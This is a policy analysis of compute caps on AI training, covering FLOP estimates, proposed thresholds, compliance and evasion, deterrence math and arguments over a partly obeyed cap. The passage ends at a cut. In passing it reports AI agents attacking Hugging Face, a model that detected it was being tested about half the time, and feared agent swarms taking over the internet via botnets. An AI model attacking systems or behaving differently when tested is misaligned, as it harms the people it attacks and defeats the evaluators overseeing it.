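# Evaluating compute caps under partial compliance and evasion

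## Compute caps and what it means to comply with one

A compute cap is a rule that forbids training an AI model with more than a stated amount of computation. Its supporters mostly want to stop, or at least delay, AI systems too capable for people to control. They target computation because the most capable models have needed enormous amounts of it. Several research groups have drafted international caps, and in September 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that contains a temporary one. Under any of these plans, some states would stay out, some companies would cheat or delay complying, and some of the forbidden work would move elsewhere. A cap's value depends on how much of this happens, so an analyst has to start with what the rule forbids and whom it binds.

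### Measuring training compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it, often hundreds of billions) until its outputs fit a large body of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. FLOP/s is the number of these operations that hardware performs per second.

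A total can come from the model's design or from the hardware. The usual approximation from the design is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments in the training data. For each token, each parameter costs about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training procedure works out the correction. A model with 10^11 parameters and 10^13 tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The hardware calculation is:

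training compute = chips × rated speed × running time × share of rated speed achieved

An inspector with access only to the building can still try to calculate compute from the hardware. If the developer's records show a much smaller number, the inspector has reason to ask questions.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) equates hardware rated at 5,000 trillion FLOP/s with five H100s or sixteen of Nvidia's older A100s. One H100 is therefore rated at about 10^15 FLOP/s, but real training runs reach only part of that speed. At half the rated speed, 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 23 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

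### Why limit compute and not something else

Data and algorithms can be sent across a border by email, but frontier training also takes thousands of chips, which are physical objects that draw power and give off heat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for verification on this need for large numbers of chips, and on AI chips being expensive and specialised.

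Very few companies can make these chips, too. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks. Only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Taiwan's TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) produce that memory. A government that wanted to count new chips at the source would have only a few companies to check.

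Counting the chips already sold is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. That is impressive for outsiders, but it would not be enough for an arms inspector, and knowing who owns a chip does not establish which building it is in.

Compute also has the advantage that it can be estimated before training starts. A developer has to book the chips in advance, so it knows roughly how large the run will be. It learns what the model can do only after training, which is too late for a ban on dangerous capabilities to serve its main purpose.

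The obvious objection is that compute is a proxy. The law firm Cravath lists other ways to sort models, including benchmark scores, parameter counts, revenue and numbers of users. Some US policymakers are moving away from compute. In October 2026 the US Treasury proposed dropping the compute thresholds from its rules on investment in foreign AI companies. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the department's reason: "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". According to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, Senator Warner's Secure AI Act also defines a frontier model by what it can do.

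The objection is strong, particularly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year, according to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. A fixed cap therefore allows more capable models over time unless someone lowers it. But the Treasury wants to identify every advanced model, while a cap has a narrower purpose. It needs a threshold that dangerous models are unlikely to fall below for some years and that an inspector can check. No capability test yet gives inspectors something they can check before training begins.

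### Caps and reporting thresholds

Most laws that mention training compute set reporting thresholds, not caps. A developer may train above the threshold if it meets certain duties. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes such thresholds as an initial filter for models that may pose a high risk. The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose "systemic risk", and it requires their providers to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, also uses 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents.

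A good compliance record under the EU Act would be weak evidence that the same companies would obey a compute cap. Complying with a reporting threshold takes a large developer some staff time and some disclosure, whereas complying with a cap means giving up the model.

Licensing falls in between. Some proposals let a developer train above a certain level only with an authority's approval. If the authority never approves anything, that level is the real cap.

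Several other limits on compute get mixed up with caps:

- A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would restrict building. It leaves the size of a training run alone.
- A US export rule of November 2026 requires licences to supply chips to overseas data centres that may serve Chinese companies. UA.News' *US prepares licensing for AI chips for foreign data centers*, relaying TechCrunch, puts the expected size threshold at about 750 H100s. This controls supply.
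- Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. In their illustration that share falls from 66% to 20%, with no ceiling on any single run.

### The proposed levels

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements and found four that specify a number. One is by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction. Another is Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which presents a design for a "Compute Pause Button". The other two are Andrea Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path* (2025) and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025).

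The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the congressional bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would also impose a compute cap, though a temporary one. The bill would permanently outlaw systems that surpass people across most fields. It would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which the House version defines as systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The pause, and with it the cap, would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set its rules, as Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*.

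The last column of the table applies the hardware formula to a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents running at half its rated speed. A site of that size is roughly the smallest that satellites can reliably pick out.

| Proposal | Training forbidden | Licence or monitoring | Limits on hardware | Time to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | above 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | above 10^22 FLOP | no more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside monitored sites | 2.3 days |
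| Al Ramiah and colleagues | above 10^25 FLOP | none stated | none stated | 23 days |
| Sanders–Casar bill (House version) | from 10^25 FLOP, during the pause | charter after the pause | none stated | 23 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^25 FLOP | licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 | 6.3 years |
| Aguirre | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^25 FLOP | licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 | 6.3 years |

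Miotti and colleagues' hardware ban at 10^19 FLOP/s corresponds to about 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre's hardware limit to about 100,000. Hardware held to 10^19 FLOP/s would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^27 FLOP. If that limit covers the machines a model trains on, an honest developer would reach it long before the cap.

The same calculation shows why Scher and colleagues set a figure as low as 16 chips. Sixteen H100s at half speed pass the 10^22 monitoring level in about two weeks, but they need about four years to pass 10^24. Such a cluster cost around $500,000 in 2025. A much larger cluster could break the ban soon enough that an evader might be willing to wait, so the draft bars larger clusters outside monitored sites instead of only requiring owners to register them.

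Developers publish few compute totals, so comparing these caps with existing models requires estimates. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed their threshold, though neither was the largest model of its day. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates from April 2025 of about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^26. A cap at 10^27 would have been above nearly every public model that spring.

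It may leave none now. According to the same paper, frontier training compute grew four to five times a year over the past decade. Twenty months at that rate multiplies compute by ten to fifteen, which would put the largest runs of December 2026 at 10^27 FLOP or above. This estimate extrapolates from an old trend and could be several times too high or too low.

The level of a cap also determines how many parties its enforcers have to monitor. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) observes that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and that each does so once or twice a year. A cap at the frontier therefore applies to those few companies, while a cap at 10^24 FLOP applies to anyone who can get 10,000 chips for about three days, or fewer chips for longer.

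### Joining, complying, evading, moving

People mean different things when they say that a cap "would not be obeyed." Four terms distinguish these meanings, and the Sanders–Casar bill illustrates most of the terms.

**Participation** is whether the cap binds a state or firm. The bill would not bind a developer in Beijing that trains on Chinese chips in China, so its 10^26 run would break no rule, even if the run worried the US government.

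**Compliance** means that a party bound by the cap keeps to it. A Californian company that stops its run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP complies. A rival that continues to 3 × 10^25 FLOP while its lawyers challenge the statute does not comply, although it hides nothing.

**Evasion** is a bound party's deliberate attempt to exceed the cap undetected. For example, the first company might declare its 9 × 10^24 run and then finish training the model at a site it has never reported.

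**Displacement** is the movement of forbidden work to places or actors that the cap does not reach. No cap has existed yet, so there are no direct examples, but export controls offer a close parallel. The US restricts sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, and some of those companies rented computing power abroad instead. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk points to the Chinese developer Moonshot, which according to the White House trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Displacement differs from diversion, in which the chips themselves move from a permitted buyer to a forbidden one.

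Each failure needs its own remedy. Scher and colleagues concede that methods for detecting covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones. Their draft agreement responds to overt violations with sanctions and, at the extreme, by disrupting the project. It relies on export controls against states outside the agreement. Spending more on inspectors would therefore help with evasion but wouldn't affect a country that never signed.

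What counts as compliance also depends on the wording of the cap, which differs between the drafts. Suppose a developer has a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and wants to fine-tune it (train it a little further for some task) with another 10^21 FLOP. That is far below the separate post-training limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Under the House bill, as The Standard describes it, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system during the pause, so the same fine-tuning would be a violation. An estimate of "90% compliance" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author specifies both the rule and what the percentage is a share of. If nine out of ten developers comply and the tenth owns 40% of the chips, compliance is 90% when measured by developers but 60% when measured by chips.

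### Where the politics stands

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have a binding cap on training compute in force, so there is no compliance record. Calls to slow down have nonetheless become respectable inside the industry. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes pacing to mean moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, also called for pacing in September. President Trump rejected a slowdown within days, saying America must stay ahead of China, and *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) notes that Amodei himself conceded a verifiable US–China limit may be out of reach. Later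 that month, Axios reported that Washington had announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither step, as reported, limits training compute. On November 30, Amodei published an outline for legislation with a speed limit on AI systems that help build their successors, but Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes him calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The Sanders–Casar bill went to committee in both chambers, and *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI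 is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

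## What a partly obeyed cap achieves

Suppose Congress passes the Sanders–Casar bill in 2027 and nine out of ten of the training runs it forbids never happen. Stopping those nine prevents most of the damage if every forbidden run would have done its own share, but matters much less if the tenth run alone can produce an AI that nobody can control. An analyst therefore has to choose which outcome to evaluate before estimating compliance, because the outcome determines how fast the benefit falls as compliance falls.

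Supporters of slowing down often have several goals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, names loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He also wants more time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Economic disruption probably grows with the number of capable models and of firms using them, while loss of control might take only one model. An evaluation can include both but has to calculate them separately.

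### Drawing the baseline

The benefit of a cap is the difference between what happens with it and the baseline, the best forecast of what would happen without it. To build the baseline, an analyst lists every developer that could exceed the cap, then forecasts when each would do so and what the resulting models could do. The analyst repeats the forecast with the cap in force and compares the two.

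Developers sometimes slow down voluntarily, and a cap shouldn't get credit for that delay. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, from 80,000 Hours, describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026. Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a post by Amodei that Common Dreams reproduced. Suppose the leading developer could build a model with a dangerous capability by June 2027, but its own safety pauses would push that to August. Under a cap, the fastest developer that ignores the rule builds one in March 2028. The cap therefore adds seven months of delay, counted from August, rather than the nine months counted from June.

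The baseline should also include the effects of other policies. New US rules make it much harder for Chinese companies to use Nvidia's best chips through data centres abroad, and the president of Tencent has said that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. A cap that took effect in 2027 would coincide with this slowdown but would not have caused it.

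Developers outside the cap are harder to forecast because their progress depends partly on the developers inside it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Chinese labs train on the outputs of US models (distillation), adopt techniques that US labs have already proven, and buy training data months later at a lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind the US frontier and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. Copying China's baseline unchanged into the forecast with the cap would therefore be a mistake, because Chinese labs would have less to follow if US labs stopped.

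The pace of the baseline is disputed. Amodei believes AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems now help build their successors. If he is right, a forecast that extends the past decade's growth in training compute will predict dangerous models too late. Running the evaluation with both a slow and a fast baseline is safer than choosing one.

### When harm adds up across runs

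Some harms grow roughly in proportion to the forbidden work. For instance, more capable models used by more people probably mean more fraud and more disrupted jobs. If compliance prevents 90% of that work, it prevents about 90% of the harm. The percentage has to measure the share of harm prevented, not the share of developers who comply.

Displacement lowers the figure. If a share d of the work that compliant developers give up moves to places the cap does not reach, then:

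share of benefit kept = compliance × (1 − d)

With 90% compliance and a fifth of the abandoned work moving elsewhere, the cap prevents 72% of the harm. Each extra percentage point of compliance prevents the same amount of harm here, so inspectors do as much good by raising compliance from 50% to 60% as by raising it from 90% to 100%.

### When one run is enough

Now take a harm that a single forbidden run can cause, such as an AI that escapes human control and does catastrophic damage. The cap succeeds only if every possible evader fails or holds back. If n parties each have a chance p of completing a forbidden run, and their chances are independent, then:

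chance of no forbidden run = (1 − p)^n

If five parties each have an independent 10% chance of breaking the cap, the chance that none of them does is 0.9^5, or 59%, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one does. The table shows the chance of no forbidden run for other numbers of parties and other chances of evasion.

| Possible evaders | 2% chance each | 5% chance each | 10% chance each |
|---|---|---|---|
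| 5 | 90% | 77% | 59% |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 20 | 67% | 36% | 12% |

Improvements in compliance matter most when compliance is already high. Raising each of the five parties' chance of complying from 50% to 60% lifts the chance of no forbidden run from 3% to 8%. Raising it from 90% to 100% lifts the chance of no forbidden run from 59% to 100%. An enforcement body worried about this kind of harm therefore has reason to spend heavily on the last few plausible evaders, and a lower cap increases how many there are.

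The 10% needs a time period. If it is a chance per year, the five parties have a 59% chance of getting through one year without a violation and a 21% chance of getting through three. These figures assume that each party's chance of a violation is independent of the others'. But five hidden projects that buy chips from the same smuggler might all collapse when police arrest him. If the five could only succeed or fail together, the chance of a year without a violation would be 90% instead of 59%.

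A 59% chance of no forbidden run means 59% of the benefit only if, without the cap, a forbidden run would certainly happen and any such run would certainly cause the harm. Suppose each run has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and all five developers would train without a cap. The baseline risk is then 41%. With the cap, each developer has a 10% chance of training, and so a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, which makes the overall risk about 5%. The cap has removed 88% of the risk, close to the 90% it would remove if the risks from each run simply added up.

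If each run that breaks the cap has a few per cent chance of causing disaster, violations reduce the cap's benefit roughly in proportion to their number. The common argument that a single violation makes a cap pointless holds only if a single run is very likely to be disastrous.

### When the aim is delay

If supporters only want to postpone a dangerous capability, the benefit is the time that the fastest evader or outsider loses:

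delay = earliest date with the cap − earliest date in the baseline

Even if 99 out of 100 developers obey the cap, the delay depends on the one that doesn't, so the percentage that comply does not enter this calculation.

If a cap binds US developers but not Chinese ones, a Chinese lab will reach the capability first instead of a US lab. On ChinaTalk's figures, the capability would arrive about seven months later than without the cap if Chinese labs kept the head start they gained by drafting behind US labs and continued at the same speed. The delay would be about 13 months if they slowed to the pace that their own chips and research allow. Amodei thinks that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability, spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. A US-only stop would provide about a year at best, the bottom of that range.

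A hidden facility would usually be slower than a foreign rival. A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents running at half their rated speed needs 23 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. An evader with 2,000 would need just over three years. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the evader could match the capability in about two years by starting later, when the run would need less compute. The cap would still have delayed the model by well over a year.

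The same fall in required compute limits the delay that even perfect compliance can achieve. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fit under a cap of 10^25 FLOP in about two years, unless regulators lowered the cap or the cap itself slowed research on algorithms. When critics say that evasion leaves a cap with "only" a year of delay, it is often right to compare that year with the two years under full compliance rather than with a permanent delay.

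### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied these patterns as problems of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. They usually assumed that the total supply was the sum of individual contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. The supply equals the smallest contribution under a weakest-link rule and the largest under a best-shot rule. His example of a weakest link, retold in *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology*, is an island whose residents each build part of a dyke, so how well everyone is protected depends on the lowest stretch.

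Scott Barrett applied a similar scheme to states in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*. As Anomaly (2009) summarises the book in a review, slowing climate change depends on aggregate effort, so it doesn't require Monaco's help. Eradicating polio is a weakest-link problem, because the disease survives if any country fails to stamp it out. Deflecting an asteroid takes a single best effort by one capable country.

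Limiting a harm that adds up across runs is like slowing climate change, where the result depends on everyone's total effort. Preventing a harm that one run can cause is like eradicating polio, where the result depends on the weakest effort. Delay also depends on the weakest effort, since the least restrained developer sets the date. To cover cases in between, Hirshleifer's correction to his paper ranks contributions from smallest to largest and gives each a weight. Equal weights produce the ordinary sum, and putting all the weight on the smallest produces the weakest link. Runs that each carry a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe fall between these extremes, which is why the cap in that example kept so much of its benefit.

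Hirshleifer found that people undersupply weakest-link goods less badly than ordinary public goods, because any one contributor can limit the total. This is encouraging for a compute cap as long as everyone expects everyone else to comply. A government that is sure somebody will cheat has much less reason to restrict its own companies.

The best-shot rule explains much of the disagreement over partly obeyed caps. Some people think safety depends mainly on the most careful developer building powerful AI first, perhaps because it could then use that AI to defend everyone else. They see safety as closer to the asteroid problem, so they think a cap that slows the careful developer weakens the best shot. People who think any developer might lose control see a weakest-link problem and want the slowdown.

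### The case that a leaky cap is worse than none

Much of the current argument took shape in 2023, after an open letter called for a pause on training more powerful models. Belrose replied in *AI pause will likely backfire* that a pause would increase the risk of catastrophe. She considered a global pause highly unlikely. When a commenter defended a pause as a stopgap until stronger international rules arrived, Belrose asked whether a pause would be worse than no pause if those rules never came.

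**Developers who ignore the cap gain on those who obey it.** If the US pauses and China doesn't, China narrows the gap, and the US resumes with the same dangerous work to do and less time to do it before China catches up. Opponents of a pause in 2023 also argued that the companies most concerned about safety would be the most likely to obey. A voluntary or weakly enforced cap would therefore help less careful companies take the lead.

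The same concern dominates the official US position. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, quotes President Trump's view that "whoever wins AI wins". 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, who put the US only six to nine months ahead and concluded that "every month counts". The Dossier's opinion piece *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify China's side of a pacing agreement, so it would slow "exactly one country: ours". Amodei partly agrees. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes his warning that projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

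Anthropic argued in 2026 that the political systems in which the most advanced AI appears will shape the rules for its use, and that authoritarian governments would use it for repression and military advantage. If that is right, a partly obeyed cap can do harm even when the rival's model stays under human control.

A similar shift can happen between companies. 80,000 Hours points out that when one company holds back, its rivals can use each week to win over its customers, investors and researchers. One violation could therefore lead to others. OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to say that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

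**Forbidden work becomes secret.** After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, the research organisation METR investigated and published its findings, so outsiders know a fair amount about what went wrong. A developer training in breach of a cap wouldn't invite METR in. It would also have trouble hiring openly, asking other companies for help or warning anybody about a dangerous result. Amodei's plan relies on outside evaluators inside every frontier company, and they can only work at known sites. The same training run might therefore be more dangerous in a hidden facility than in a legal one.

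A cap reduces oversight if it leads a monitored company to train in secret instead. But if the company stops training and a project that would have been secret anyway continues, the cap hasn't made that project any more secret.

**Chips could accumulate during a cap and allow a jump when it ends.** Companies could keep buying chips to run existing models for customers, then switch them to training once the cap ended. If the stock of chips grew enough to support the usual four- to fivefold yearly growth in training runs, the largest possible run after a two-year cap would be 16 to 25 times as large as at the start. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, each operation would achieve about nine times as much. Developers would go straight to a model far more capable than any they had studied, without the several intermediate models they had expected to learn from.

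Regulators can reduce the jump by raising the cap in steps. They could also restrict the hardware, as Miotti and colleagues and Aguirre propose. Amodei's November outline for legislation includes another possible delay, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop its successor, according to Common Dreams. These plans assume that the cap will end in an orderly way, but a partly obeyed cap is more likely to collapse abruptly, for instance after one government catches another cheating. Companies in the country that discovered the cheating would then have idle training capacity and an urgent reason to use it.

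Belrose expected alignment research to enter a "winter" during a pause, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because researchers had no new evidence to refute them. That harm could occur even if everyone obeyed the cap, and so could the jump. Only the loss of the lead and the move into secrecy get worse when some parties don't comply. An analyst should keep these effects separate, since better enforcement would help with the lead and with secrecy but not with a research winter.

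In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to draw the same distinction. Amodei calls a pause undesirable partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Mowshowitz asks him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Anyone who objects to a leaky cap could usefully answer that question, because someone who would also reject a perfect cap objects to more than the leaks.

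### The case that a leaky cap still helps

Treaty designers can keep evaders' projects small, as Scher and colleagues try to do with their limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. An evader can gather more chips than the rule allows, but each extra chip costs money and leaves traces. To overtake the companies that obey, a hidden project would have to match in secret what they had been doing openly with hundreds of thousands of chips.

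China is a much larger problem, since it could train openly if it stayed outside the cap, but its labs have far less compute. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top US labs have about 16 times as much, according to ChinaTalk. That advantage alone should give the US labs a lead of about 13 months, but the institute calculates that distillation closes about half of that lead.

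Those figures imply that each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months. If regulators made US labs give up half their compute, the labs would lose roughly that much of their lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* uses a more generous conversion of one to two years for a tenfold advantage, or between three and a half and seven months per doubling. ChinaTalk concludes that restricting compute or research methods would take away a chunk of the US lead but probably not all of it.

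This conclusion doesn't transfer directly to a compute cap. Halving a company's compute sets it back once, and then it can grow again. A fixed cap holds the company's largest run at the same size while outsiders' runs grow, so the loss increases every month. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that China would reach the present US frontier seven to 13 months after US labs stopped advancing, though US labs could still improve their algorithms under a cap, which might lengthen that period. The US would probably lose its lead under a three-year US-only cap and probably keep it under a six-month one, so people who disagree about "a pause" can both be right if they have different lengths in mind.

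The enforcers of a cap could also slow outsiders by other means. Mint reports an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth. If the US closed off both, China would have about 55% of its present supply. By the conversion above, that would add nearly three months to the US lead. The figure is rough because some Chinese companies hold large stockpiles and others would find new middlemen. The added lead also counts as a benefit of the cap only if the US wouldn't have closed those channels anyway.

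Several supposed Chinese advantages matter less over a short period than people often assume. Qian notes that 87 out of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Plentiful electricity helps China run inefficient chips but can't replace the advanced chips it lacks. Qian also asked people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer. The objection about the lead is hard to evaluate until someone specifies how large a lead is enough.

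The case also depends on the extra time being useful. Amodei partly agrees with the critics of 2023 on this. He thinks a pause made little sense then because models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have learned little about dangerous models from studying them. He thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models. This partly answers Belrose, because a cap on new training leaves existing models available for study. If Amodei is right, a research winter is less likely now than it was in 2023.

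Amodei worries that within six to 12 months a swarm of agents as badly aligned as the ones in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A seven-month delay would be long on that timescale. Amodei argues for a managed pace rather than a compute cap, and he runs a company that would benefit if its rivals had to slow down too. But his argument about the value of time also applies to a cap.

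The time gained from a delay does not automatically go into safety, however. During its 2026 pause, OpenAI tightened its security and ran more safety tests on its Astra model. The testers found that, about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and they told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway, according to 80,000 Hours. The pause lasted only a few weeks, so it is limited evidence, but anyone who counts delay as a benefit should specify who will use the time and for what.

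### Facts that would decide between them

It would be most useful to know how much Chinese labs slow down when they can't follow US ones. Some evidence may arrive during 2027, because US labs report that their models have become harder to distill. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers harvest by 90% to 99%, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. If following US labs matters as much as ChinaTalk believes, the US lead should grow from about seven months towards 13. If it stays at seven, a US-only cap would gain less time, and the US would lose its lead sooner.

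That test is flawed because the new chip rules arrived at about the same time, so a wider gap could come from the loss of chips instead of the loss of American models to copy. A cap would remove only the models. Progress in agentic coding, where an AI writes and runs software with little supervision, might help separate the two causes. ChinaTalk points out that hidden reasoning protects coding less well, because outsiders can still see the actions a model takes and check the code by running it. If China fell behind in mathematics but kept up in coding, that would suggest the distillation safeguards were responsible.

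China's government might also respond to a US cap by speeding up, slowing down or joining. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Its parameters are the capability gap, the size of the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and the uncertainty about whether the prize exists. Depending on the conditions, both sides pause, both want to pause but fear that the other will cheat, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. Critics of a leaky cap predict the last of these. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to believe that a catastrophe would be worse for it than it had thought, but not when its chip supply is cut. If the model is right, evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI would matter more than evidence about their chips. The result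 is theoretical, and nobody has tested it on a real cap.

The effect of a leaky cap also depends on how much more careful the developers that obey it are than those that don't. Suppose extra time would halve a careful developer's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, while a careless developer's risk would stay at 30%. The cap reduces the overall risk as long as the careless developer has less than a 50% chance of winning the race. If the careless developer also used safety research published in the meantime to cut its risk to 20%, the cap could not increase the risk of catastrophe even if that developer always won. These numbers are only illustrative, and they leave out the harm that a hostile government could do with an AI it fully controlled. Someone who weighs that harm heavily will oppose a leaky cap even when the careless developer's chance of winning is much lower.

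On the evidence available in December 2026, a partly obeyed cap looks better than none if it is shorter than the lead of the developers it binds and is lifted in stages. A long cap that leaves out a capable rival looks worse than none, unless that rival would slow down a great deal without American models to learn from.

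## Estimating who would join and who would comply

An analyst has to forecast participation and compliance separately, because different people make the two decisions for different reasons. This holds even if a rival that never signs a cap and a developer that signs one and then cheats would train the same model.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) points out that international law cannot bind a state without its consent, so a government that expects to lose from a cap can refuse to sign. To forecast a government's choice, the analyst compares what it would gain from other countries' restraint with what it would give up at home, then accounts for whatever other governments have offered or threatened.

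Firms don't get this choice, although they can lobby beforehand and move their work afterwards. For a firm, the forecast has three parts:

chance of being bound and complying = chance its state joins × chance the law reaches its training runs × chance it complies if bound

With illustrative values of 50% for joining, 90% for legal coverage and 80% for compliance, the product is 36%. Of the other 64 percentage points, 50 come from the state staying out, five from gaps in the law and nine from violations, and better enforcement could recover only the last nine.

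States' decisions also depend on each other. If the US and China each had a 40% chance of joining and decided independently, both would join 16% of the time. If each still had a 40% chance but would join only if the other did, both would join 40% of the time.

State compliance also has two parts, restraining the government's own activities and regulating private ones. Chayes and Chayes observe that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, because only states run such tests. To keep a promise to cut sulphur emissions, a state has to pass laws and control power stations and drivers. A compute cap requires both kinds of compliance. A government can order its own military laboratory to stop, but it has to inspect private data centres.

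### When a penalty deters

The standard condition for deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from the best other use of their time and resources. For someone who is indifferent to risk, a penalty deters when:

chance of punishment × penalty > gain

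Suppose a developer would earn $2 billion more, after training costs, from a forbidden model than from the best model it could legally train. If it has a 30% chance of being caught and punished, the penalty must exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.3, or about $6.7 billion, to deter it.

This calculation assumes that the developer keeps its gain even when inspectors catch it. If inspectors instead have the model deleted before it earns anything, the developer collects its $2 billion only in the 70% of cases where it isn't caught, and the penalty needs to exceed $4.7 billion. Early discovery therefore lowers the required penalty by about $2 billion, but it would lower it much less if somebody had already copied the model.

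Detection doesn't guarantee punishment, and the probability in Becker's model is the chance of conviction. If inspectors detect 30% of violations and courts punish half of those, the chance of punishment is 15% and the necessary penalty doubles to $13.3 billion.

In the formula, doubling the penalty deters as much as doubling the chance of punishment, but Becker shows that this holds only for people who are indifferent to risk. People who like risk respond more to the chance of punishment, and people who dislike it respond more to the size of the penalty. The studies of seven US felonies that he cites usually found a stronger response to the chance of punishment. A developer that is losing a race and expects only the winner to make money may also be willing to gamble, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a huge but unlikely fine would stop it.

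Huge fines have other limits. A company worth $5 billion can't pay $6.7 billion, and the owners of a company already close to failure may have little left to lose. Becker also mentions that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict, so raising the penalty could lower the chance that anyone imposes it.

### Fines in present law

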